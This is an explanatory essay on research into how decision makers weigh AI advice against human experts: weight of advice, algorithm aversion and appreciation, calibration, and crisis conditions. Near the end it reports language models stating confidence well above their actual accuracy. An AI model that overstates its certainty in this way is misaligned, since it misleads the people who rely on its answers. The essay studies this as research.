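# How decision makers weigh AI advice against human experts, and how that trust is won or lost in a crisis

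## What it means to trust an adviser the right amount

Psychologists and economists who research advice taking study how people combine their own judgment with what others tell them. For most of the field's history the adviser was another person, but forecasters, doctors, military officers and ministers now often have an AI system among their advisers too. A minister deciding whether to evacuate a town might have a hydrologist's view of the river, a police commander's view of the roads and a flood probability from a machine-learning model. The minister is the decision maker, the person (or sometimes the group) that hears the advice and makes the final choice. The advisers may disagree, and the minister usually can't check any of their advice before choosing.

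Credentials no longer settle which adviser to trust, and medicine now offers a clear example. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published in *Science* a test of MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system uses a language model to simulate a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, revising their hypotheses as results come in. Most earlier medical AI took in all the symptoms and results at once, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%. On 325 emergency-department cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference material throughout, according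 to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

Suppose a doctor hears two diagnoses for one of the journal cases, one from the system and one from a generalist colleague, and only one is right. The system was wrong on 16.8% of those cases, so the colleague could have been right when the system was wrong on at most 16.8%. The system's score was 47.1 points higher than the colleague's, so the system alone was right at least 3.8 times as often as the colleague alone. A doctor who sided with the colleague for being the qualified one would usually be making a mistake.

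The comparison favours the machine in some respects. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the physicians worked alone, whereas such cases usually go to specialists or teams, whom the researchers did not test. The consultations were written simulations, and when a patient's file held no answer to a question, software could generate one that nobody had observed in the patient. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians who rechecked 71 of the emergency records corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, so the diagnoses used for scoring were not always reliable. The researchers also did not measure whether any patient got better. A hospital study in Boston is planned next.

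None of this justifies siding with credentials as a rule, at least when the experts are generalists. GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, scored 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short prompt, UA.News reports. The simulated panel added about four points, so most of the advantage came from the kind of model that a doctor can open on a phone. But the system and the physicians worked separately, and the study had no decision maker to weigh their diagnoses. The scores therefore help show how much weight the AI's diagnoses deserve, but not how much a doctor would give them.

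### How researchers measure the pull of advice

Psychologists measure the weight people give to advice with an experiment called the judge–advisor system. A participant answers a question, usually with a number. The participant then sees an adviser's answer to the same question and gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from the first. Often the experimenters pay for accuracy, so that people have a reason to use good advice. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, used this design and the field's usual measure, the weight of advice:

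weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates that a flood will cut off 100 households, the adviser estimates 160, and the participant settles on 124. The gap between the two first estimates was 60 and the participant moved 24 towards the adviser's, so the weight is 24 ÷ 60, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright.

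A few people's answers fall outside this scale because they move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers usually record these as 0 and 1 respectively. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and researchers drop the answer from the analysis, which happened about 1% of the time in Haran and Weisel's experiments. The measure therefore cannot capture the effect of an adviser's agreement, which may give a hesitant minister the confidence to act.

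The formula describes what people do. What they ought to do depends on how accurate they and the adviser are. If the two make independent errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate final estimates on average is

best weight = s² ÷ (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own error and a that of the adviser's. (Strictly, each is a root-mean-square error.) Two equally good judges should split the difference, a weight of 0.5. An adviser whose errors are half the size of the listener's deserves 0.8. The participant who gave a weight of 0.4 was in effect treating the adviser's errors as about 22% larger than the participant's own. People tend to err in that direction: Haran and Weisel cite a long line of work in which decision makers underuse advice and lean too heavily on their own opinions.

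When a person consults both a human adviser and an AI, their final estimate is a weighted average of their own first estimate and the two pieces of advice, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose the first estimate is still 100, the human adviser suggests 130 and the AI suggests 160. Weights of 0.5 for the person, 0.2 for the human adviser and 0.3 for the AI give 50 + 26 + 48, which is again 124. The result is also 124 if the person puts 0.4 on the AI's advice or 0.8 on the human's, ignores the other adviser, and leaves the remaining weight on their own estimate. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a single answer how much the person relied on each adviser. To separate the weights, the experimenter has to vary the two pieces of advice independently over many questions, or show them one at a time and record an estimate after each.

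The same rule gives the best weights for more sources, with each weighted in proportion to one over its squared error. If the decision maker and the human adviser are typically off by 20 households and the AI by 10, the AI should get two-thirds of the weight and each of the humans a sixth. It matters a good deal that this assumes independent errors. If the hydrologist looked at the AI's output before the briefing, a minister who hears from both is partly hearing the AI twice.

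### Believing an adviser and acting on the advice

Trust is the belief that an adviser will be right or helpful, while reliance is acting on the advice, whatever one believes about its source. The two often go together, and experimenters tend to infer trust from reliance because they can observe reliance directly. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control, but acknowledges that philosophers distinguish trust from reliance.

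There are also practical reasons to separate trusting advice from following it. A nurse may respond to an alarm she thinks is false because hospital rules require it. A minister may believe a model's forecast and still decline to act on it, because a forecast that nobody can explain is hard to defend in parliament. Accuracy is only one of the things people want from advice. Haran and Weisel list other motives, including sharing responsibility for a decision and legitimising a view the person already holds.

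People can also rely more on an adviser for reasons that carry no information about the adviser's accuracy. In Haran and Weisel's experiments, each adviser first received ten points, worth money, and chose to pass either one or all ten to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever was passed, and the partner could later return some of it, so passing all ten showed trust. Participants in the partner's role then answered questions with advice from the same person. They relied more on advisers who had passed all ten, whether the advice was good or poor, although the gesture was no evidence of what the adviser knew. A long-serving aide presumably has some of this influence over a minister. All the advisers in these experiments were people, so it is an open question whether an AI can gain the same influence.

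Calibration has two meanings in this field. An adviser's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the adviser is right. For example, of all the diagnoses to which an AI gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. A listener's trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the adviser is on the kind of case at hand. Either can exist without the other. If an adviser claims to be 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time, a listener who has learned to treat "90%" as 70% has calibrated trust, even though the adviser's confidence is badly calibrated.

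Most listeners do not make that correction. Haran and Weisel note that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy, even when advisers exaggerate it to persuade, and even though earlier research found the link between confidence and accuracy to be weak or absent. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can fail to show which answers are wrong. If an AI gave every answer an 80% probability of being correct, and was right on 80% of them, its listener would have no help in spotting the other 20%.

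### Why the rate of following is not enough

Many real decisions are choices between options, so there are no numerical estimates to average. The obvious way to measure reliance is then to count how often people follow the advice, but this can mislead badly. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two people, Ana and Ben, each follow it 80 times. By this measure they rely on the AI equally, and both seem to match their reliance to its accuracy.

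| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 64 | 76 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (overreliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (underreliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Right in the end, if each case has only two options | 68 | 92 |

Ana followed 80% of the AI's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. She could have matched those rates by choosing at random which answers to follow. Ben followed 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Ben has discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, which Ana lacks. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Ana made each of these errors 16 times, and Ben made each 4 times.

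Ana ends up with 68 right answers, fewer than the 80 she would have had by accepting everything. Someone who cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong does better to follow the more accurate party every time than to reject some of its answers. Ben's 92 depends on there being just two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. In diagnosis there may be dozens. If Ben replaced the 16 wrong diagnoses he rejected with wrong ones of his own, he would finish with 76, fewer than the AI alone. He has to get more than 4 of those 16 right to do better than the AI.

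These definitions depend on outcomes, so someone who sensibly follows a highly reliable adviser on the one occasion when it fails has overrelied. Irlenbusch defines the terms by evidence instead: overreliance is following an AI despite signs that it is unreliable, and underreliance is rejecting a useful one despite credible evidence that it performs well. This is fairer to the individual, but cases are harder to count because somebody has to judge what the evidence showed at the time. Under either definition, Irlenbusch stresses, the rate of use alone cannot show whether reliance is calibrated. Experiments have found that people can lean either way, showing algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is better, or algorithm appreciation, a tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine.

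### What a crisis changes

"Crisis conditions" here means a combination of high stakes, little time, incomplete information and few chances to learn from outcomes. Each could plausibly raise or lower trust in an AI adviser.

When the stakes are high, accuracy matters more, which favours whichever adviser has the better record. Blame also has more serious consequences, so some decision makers will want a named expert to share the responsibility, while others may find it convenient to blame the AI. Fear and grief may matter as well. Haran and Weisel describe a 2005 study by White in which an adviser's benevolence made people more receptive to advice in emotionally difficult decisions, while expertise mattered more in easier ones. That would help a human adviser who visibly cares about the people at risk, even against an AI with a better record.

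People who are short of time may accept the first usable answer, and an AI can often supply one in seconds. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, would do the most harm here because nobody has time to check. But people in a hurry also fall back on habit, which for many officials means phoning someone they know. Time pressure may also prevent people from making a first estimate. A commander who sees the AI's recommendation before forming a view has no independent judgment to weigh against it, so the weight-of-advice formula lacks the initial estimate it requires.

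Missing information makes everyone less accurate, and the best weight for an AI's advice depends on whose accuracy suffers more. If the decision maker's errors and the AI's both double, the right weight does not change. If the AI's errors start at half the size of the decision maker's and only the AI's double, the right weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An AI might lose less accuracy than people because it can combine many fragments of information quickly, or more because the situation is unlike anything in its training data. Its record in calmer conditions may not show which. Libnanews notes, for instance, that Microsoft's emergency cases left out patients who went straight to intensive care. The system's 80.3% score is therefore a poor guide to how far a doctor should trust it with the sickest patients.

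A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the advice was good, but a minister may order only one evacuation in a career and so has almost no chance to correct too much or too little trust in an AI. With so little feedback, one conspicuous failure can count for more than a long run of unnoticed successes. Acting on advice can also make it impossible to tell whether the advice was right. If a doctor treats a patient because of an AI's warning and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the warning may have been false.

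## Laboratory tests of the same advice from a person or a machine

Experimenters can ask questions with known answers, whereas a doctor or a minister may never learn whether an adviser was right. Experimenters can also give two groups identical advice, tell one group it came from a person and the other that it came from a machine, and compare how far each group shifts its answers towards the advice. Any systematic difference then reflects what people believe about the source.

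*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people to measure how much people use advice in general. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The description was the only characteristic tested that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice overall. Age, gender and how individualistic a country's culture was made no measurable difference.

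People gave even the advisers with good descriptions slightly less than the 0.5 weight that an equally accurate adviser should get. The rule for the best weight implies that they treated these advisers as making errors about 4% larger than their own, and the advisers with poor descriptions as making errors about 46% larger. Descriptions can be wrong, and Bailey and colleagues point out that people lose the benefit of accurate advice if they think it is poor, and give inaccurate advice too much weight if they think it is good.

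### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known experiments on machine advice used simple statistical models rather than what most people would now call AI. By 2015, psychologists had known for decades that such models usually predict better than human experts, and that people often prefer the experts anyway. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tried to explain why. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and used application data to predict how well past business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

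Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw their results. Others saw the model's results, saw both, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat their own forecasts. The same happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who shrugs off picking a slow route but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same error.

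*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) noted that the dislike of algorithms found in this work was limited to participants who had seen the model perform. The others had either preferred the model or been indifferent. Many later researchers nonetheless cited the work as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues then directly measured how much weight participants gave to advice, in most cases giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. The advice was usually an average of earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm.

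| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight, human | Weight, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the pop charts | 215 | 275 earlier participants combined | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 48 earlier participants | 0.26 | 0.38 |
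| Guess the weight again | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The algorithm had more influence every time, even in the matchmaking task, where one might expect people to trust human intuition. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the matchmaking result, and the researchers expected, on average, that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. In the second weight-guessing experiment, another 52 participants could choose which adviser to hear from, and 39 picked the algorithm.

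The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their pay in a task from Dietvorst and colleagues' work, which involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore probably overconfidence in one's own judgment, which would also lead people to discount a human adviser.

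The preference for the algorithm's advice disappeared among professionals. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 members of the public, and asked them to guess the weight in the photograph and give probabilities for three events in business and world politics. The public again gave the algorithm more weight than the human source. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts after receiving the algorithm's advice were less accurate than the public's. The evidence that the professionals discounted advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate, because the accuracy result rests on only three events and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so two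 days before the deadline.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it far too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that the human advice came from one person picked at random out of 314, while the algorithm drew on all 314. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. One random stranger should get about 0.5. An average of 314 independent guesses, if they share no common bias, should get 314/315, or almost 1. Participants therefore underweighted the algorithm much more than they underweighted the stranger.

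### Which person, and which machine

The human advisers in these experiments were mostly ordinary participants. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that this was typical of studies that found appreciation. In studies that found aversion, the person was more often a physician, a financial expert or someone "very well qualified", and the machine was described only as "a computer" or "an algorithm".

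Hou and Jung tested whether the descriptions alone could reverse the result. In one experiment, the advisers were an AI with a grand name and another online worker, both supposedly having scored higher than most people in an earlier experiment. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.57 and the worker 0.45. In the next experiment, the human adviser was described as a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine as an algorithm that combined several online workers' answers. Participants gave the experts a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm 0.45. Only the descriptions changed between the experiments, and differences in how expert each source seemed statistically accounted for the differences in weight.

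A third experiment compared six descriptions. The average weights were 0.69 for the experts, 0.61 for the AI, 0.56 for a computer, 0.51 for the algorithm, 0.44 for a randomly picked person and 0.41 for the high-scoring online worker. The weights varied more among the three human descriptions than among the three machine descriptions, so the kind of human may be the most important detail, and a simple comparison of humans with machines leaves it out.

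Hou and Jung discarded most of their participants, keeping 47 of 120, 36 of 120 and 129 of 408, partly because of how those people had responded to the advice. They set that rule in advance, but the results still come from an unusually selected group. The advice was also the participant's own answer plus or minus a random amount, so it contained no information about the correct answer. The weights therefore measure how persuasive each description was, and cannot show whether participants were right to follow the advice.

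An experiment with a language model fits the same pattern. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, Fu and Hanaki (2024, revised February 2026) asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to read 30 news articles and estimate how much of each a human had written. People wrote some of the articles, the early language model GPT-2 wrote others, and the rest combined human and machine writing. The students then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student, and answered again. In their revised answers, they gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.592 and other students' estimates a weight of 0.326.

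Advice from other students and from ChatGPT was almost equally accurate, missing by about 28 points on a 100-point scale. The participants' own first estimates missed by about 29. Participants should therefore have given either source a weight of about 0.5, but they gave other students too little and ChatGPT slightly too much.

In 2025 Fu and Hanaki recruited another 133 students and added advice from linguists. Participants gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and that of students from the earlier sessions 0.322. The linguists' estimates missed by about 31 points, slightly more than ChatGPT's, though unlike the students they had no financial reason to try hard. Participants could not tell which advice was more accurate, because they saw no scores until the end. They also gave ChatGPT less weight than participants had in the first sessions, in 2023 and 2024. Fu and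 Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to spot AI-written text had changed, but they had also moved a questionnaire about those beliefs to before the task.

GPT-4 is several generations old. A current model's advice would probably deserve a different weight on this task, but people who see only the name "ChatGPT" and a number would have little reason to weigh it differently. People also do not always favour AI over their peers. Fu and Hanaki cite 2025 work by Zheng and colleagues that found no such tendency in numerical estimates.

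### Whether to use advice, and how much

An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves a little toward the advice, or that half the people move more than halfway and the rest do not move at all. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) proposed a two-step model that separates these possibilities. A person first decides whether to use the advice (activation), then decides how far to move (integration).

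Vodrahalli and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,100 online workers. In the main experiments, participants dated paintings, identified American cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in online comments or guessed people's income bracket from census data. Each question had two possible answers, and participants put a slider between them to show how sure they were. They then saw advice that they believed was 80% accurate, and could move the slider. The researchers counted someone as having used the advice if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length.

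| Task | Used human advice | Used AI advice | Which source participants expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |
| Incomes | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |

People were more willing to use advice from whichever source they thought was better at the task. Among those who used it, the amount they changed their answers did not differ significantly between advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to change it, and the less they changed it when they did. Participants in Britain and Asia behaved in much the same way, although in Asia the link between thinking a source was better and using its advice was too weak to be sure of.

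If this model is right, calling an adviser an AI mostly affects whether people listen. But when Fu and Hanaki applied the same model to their students, they found that the source affected both whether students responded to the advice and how far they then moved toward it. The two steps are still worth separating, because students in Osaka were more likely to respond to advice that was further from their own estimate, but then closed a smaller fraction of the gap. A mayor might likewise take notice of an alarming flood forecast but still expect a much smaller flood than it predicts.

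The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated people deciding whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluated it. The deciders generally preferred human advice, which the researchers call a "human superiority effect", while the bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, someone might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a person's but still be more willing to adopt the person's plan. The effect was weaker when a decision felt psychologically distant, such as one with little personal relevance.

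This seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' results, since their participants did act on the advice and could win money that way. But few people care much about a stranger's weight or next week's pop charts, and based on the meta-analysis, the preference for humans should be weakest on such questions. The human advisers in those experiments were also amateurs, whereas someone choosing a health plan probably imagines a professional. Comparing studies cannot fully separate these explanations. Either way, a survey in which officials rate AI advice could miss a preference for human advisers that appears only when the officials have to act.

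### After a visible mistake

In July 2021, floods in Germany killed more than 100 people. Forecasters had predicted flooding, but decision makers reacted too late. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) cites the disaster as the background to an experiment in which participants managed a flood-protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, they forecast a river's level, saw a forecast from either "an algorithm" or "a human expert", revised their own, and then learned the true level. Every centimetre of error cost them tokens, which they could exchange for money.

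The algorithm and the human expert gave identical forecasts. The first forecast was very bad, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The rest were good. If people punish machines more than humans for the same error, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice should have fallen more between the first and second rounds than the weight they gave the expert's.

Leffrang and colleagues did not find the pattern that Dietvorst and colleagues had reported, but their results do not rule it out. The estimated difference between the two changes in weight was 0.007, or −0.076 after allowing for participants' initial expectations. Only 87 people remained in the final sample, and the standard errors were about 0.13, so the second estimate is compatible with an extra penalty of about 0.33 for the algorithm or about 0.18 for the expert.

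Between the second round and the tenth, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave the expert's. This result is also shaky, because it was clearly significant only in the analysis that allowed for initial expectations. Still, it suggests that people can forgive a machine for one bad forecast when good ones follow and they see the result each time. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which would have helped them recognise the first forecast as an exception. They could reduce their reliance a little and then restore it, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to make a single all-or-nothing choice.

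The flood experiment is also a partial exception to the rule that people give more weight to advice described as an expert's. The human was an expert this time, yet participants gave the expert's advice an average weight of 0.31 and the algorithm's 0.40. People may see predicting a water level from earlier measurements as a job for a machine.

People seem to rely more on AI advice as they gain experience with it, but without deferring to it completely. *The Confidence Equation* (Lee, Cho, Woo and de Jong, *Journal of Management Studies*) reports six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings over 30 rounds, with advice from an AI. As participants saw how accurate they and the AI had been, they relied on it more and became more accurate, but they kept leaning towards their own first estimates. When the adviser was a person, participants favoured their own estimates slightly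 more. Studies with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

Participants' first estimates, made before they saw the AI's advice for that round, also moved closer to the AI's over time. Measures of reliance can therefore understate the AI's influence. A person who has learned to think like the AI may give its advice little weight in each round because their first estimate already reflects that influence. Their judgment also becomes a less useful check on the AI, since the two are more likely to make the same mistakes. An experienced analyst's agreement with a familiar model may give the minister less reason to trust the model's advice than a newcomer's agreement would.

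Researchers have tried to reduce algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in three studies that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who received one of these interventions would be more willing to use the algorithm than about 59% of people who did not. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, which corresponds to about 71%. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further research on approaches such as telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and presenting the task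 as more objective.

These remedies increase use, which is an improvement only if the algorithm is better than the alternative. Telling people that an algorithm is popular gives them little evidence that it is accurate. Giving them more control can also backfire. In a 2024 experiment by Tse and colleagues, cited by Fu and Hanaki, more freedom over the final decision led people to rely too much on an algorithm, even one that performed poorly. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which nearly 80% of participants agreed with incorrect advice from a legal expert system. Regular feedback seems safer because it can lower trust in a bad adviser as well as raise trust in a good one.

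### From single estimates to advisory teams

Most of these participants were students or online workers answering questions outside their own field for small rewards, such as a bonus of at most two pounds in the flood experiment. Results from the few professionals tested suggest that they may respond differently from the public, though not always in the same way. Logg and colleagues' national security staff heavily discounted advice from both people and machines. When Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions, the doctors used human and AI advice equally often, and more experienced doctors were less likely to use either. Both groups were small, but neither showed the public's usual preference for the machine.

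The human adviser in these experiments was also little more than a label. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that a dermatologist would normally ask a colleague they know and trust, but their participants got advice from a stranger. Participants couldn't ask the adviser to explain, notice hesitation in a voice, or remember the last time the adviser was right. Being able to do so could make a human adviser much more influential, for good reasons and bad ones. A real AI adviser is also more than a label, now that people can question a language model and ask it to defend its answer.

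The lack of time pressure in these experiments probably matters most when applying their results to a crisis. Participants usually made their own estimate before seeing the advice, which may partly explain why they were reluctant to change it. People in a hurry who skip that step could rely on a model much more than these experiments suggest.

None of these experiments gave participants conflicting advice from a human expert and an AI on the same question. Researchers compared separate groups or separate questions, or let people choose one adviser. The weights for the linguists and for ChatGPT came from different students, so we can't infer from them what a student would do after hearing both. The closest evidence comes from the credit-rating studies, where participants sometimes saw the company's rating from the previous year as well as the AI's advice. They were much more likely to follow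 the AI when the old rating was close to its recommendation, and tended to return to their own intuition when the two conflicted. If a human expert's advice has the same effect as the old rating, decision makers whose expert and AI disagree could fall back on the view they held before the briefing.

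## AI advisers that say how sure they are

An adviser's stated confidence can show a listener which answers are wrong, if it is higher when the adviser is right. A label such as "expert" or "algorithm" can't do this because it stays the same from one answer to the next. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how much stated confidence helps, and how much harm it does when it is misleading, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

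In one study, 184 people tried 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle alone, they saw an answer presented as an AI's, with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, making ten right and ten wrong. This advice was still much more accurate than most participants, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

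On eight puzzles, the stated confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was the reverse, and on the remaining five it was medium. Participants did not know about these differences. The advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with good confidence scores, but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones, a gain barely distinguishable from zero.

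Bad confidence scores made people more likely to accept wrong advice and more likely to reject right advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured each error with a ratio that equals 1 when people made the error as often as they avoided it. For people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the ratio was 0.14 with good scores and 0.46 with bad ones, so most kept their answer even when the scores were bad. For people who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, the ratio rose from 0.54 with good scores to 6.29 with bad ones, because few people took right advice when the AI seemed unsure of it.

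Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the stated confidence was wrong, because they rated advice with good scores as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Most of the results have a simpler explanation. Advice with a bad score always came with low confidence when it was right and high confidence when it was wrong, so people who just followed the confidence labels would produce the same pattern. Confidence also had a much larger effect on the usefulness ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low.

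Real confidence scores would probably help by less than 20 points. The good scores in this experiment separated right from wrong advice perfectly, but a calibrated AI that is 90% sure is still wrong one time in ten. Good and bad scores also came with different puzzles, which may explain some of the difference.

In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. The exaggeration may offset people's habit of giving good advice too little weight, but it would do harm wherever the AI is less accurate than the person it advises.

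### How researchers measure calibration

To check an AI's calibration, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. Of the answers it was "90% sure" about, nine in ten should be right. The table shows 100 answers from an imaginary AI.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if calibrated | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
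| 70% | 30 | 21 | 21 (70%) | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 14 (70%) | 20 points |

The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 9 points. A perfectly calibrated AI would score 0. This one's confidence was too high on its most confident answers and too low on its least confident ones. Its average confidence was 76% and its accuracy 75%, so comparing only the averages would have made it look almost perfectly calibrated.

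Researchers often use a score called the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The imaginary AI scores 0.57.

Language models do better than that, but not well enough to filter out most of their errors without also withholding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that AUCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding its least confident answers until only 5% were wrong meant withholding 52% of its correct answers too. With an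 AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them. An adviser that stays silent on much of what it knows is little use in an emergency, so there is a good case for giving doubtful answers and making the doubt clear.

### Doubt that never reaches the listener

Most people who consult a language model never see a confidence score, so they have to judge from its wording how reliable an answer is. Much of the information in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers before writing one is lost in that wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these internal probabilities with people's impressions. For GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, the internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants who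 read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right scored only 0.59 to 0.60. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In further experiments with 179 people, the models' explanations varied in length and in stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). Participants judged answers more likely to be right when the wording was more confident. They also did so when the explanation was longer, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that states its confidence accurately. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

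Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that advice is doubtful helps only if a better source is available, which is one reason to keep a hydrologist on hand.

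Newer models vary a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more and was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors of about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 34 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but a human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

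Weak models can be very overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered only 16% to 29% of ten-option questions correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than their internal probabilities, so their answers left out much of the uncertainty in those probabilities.

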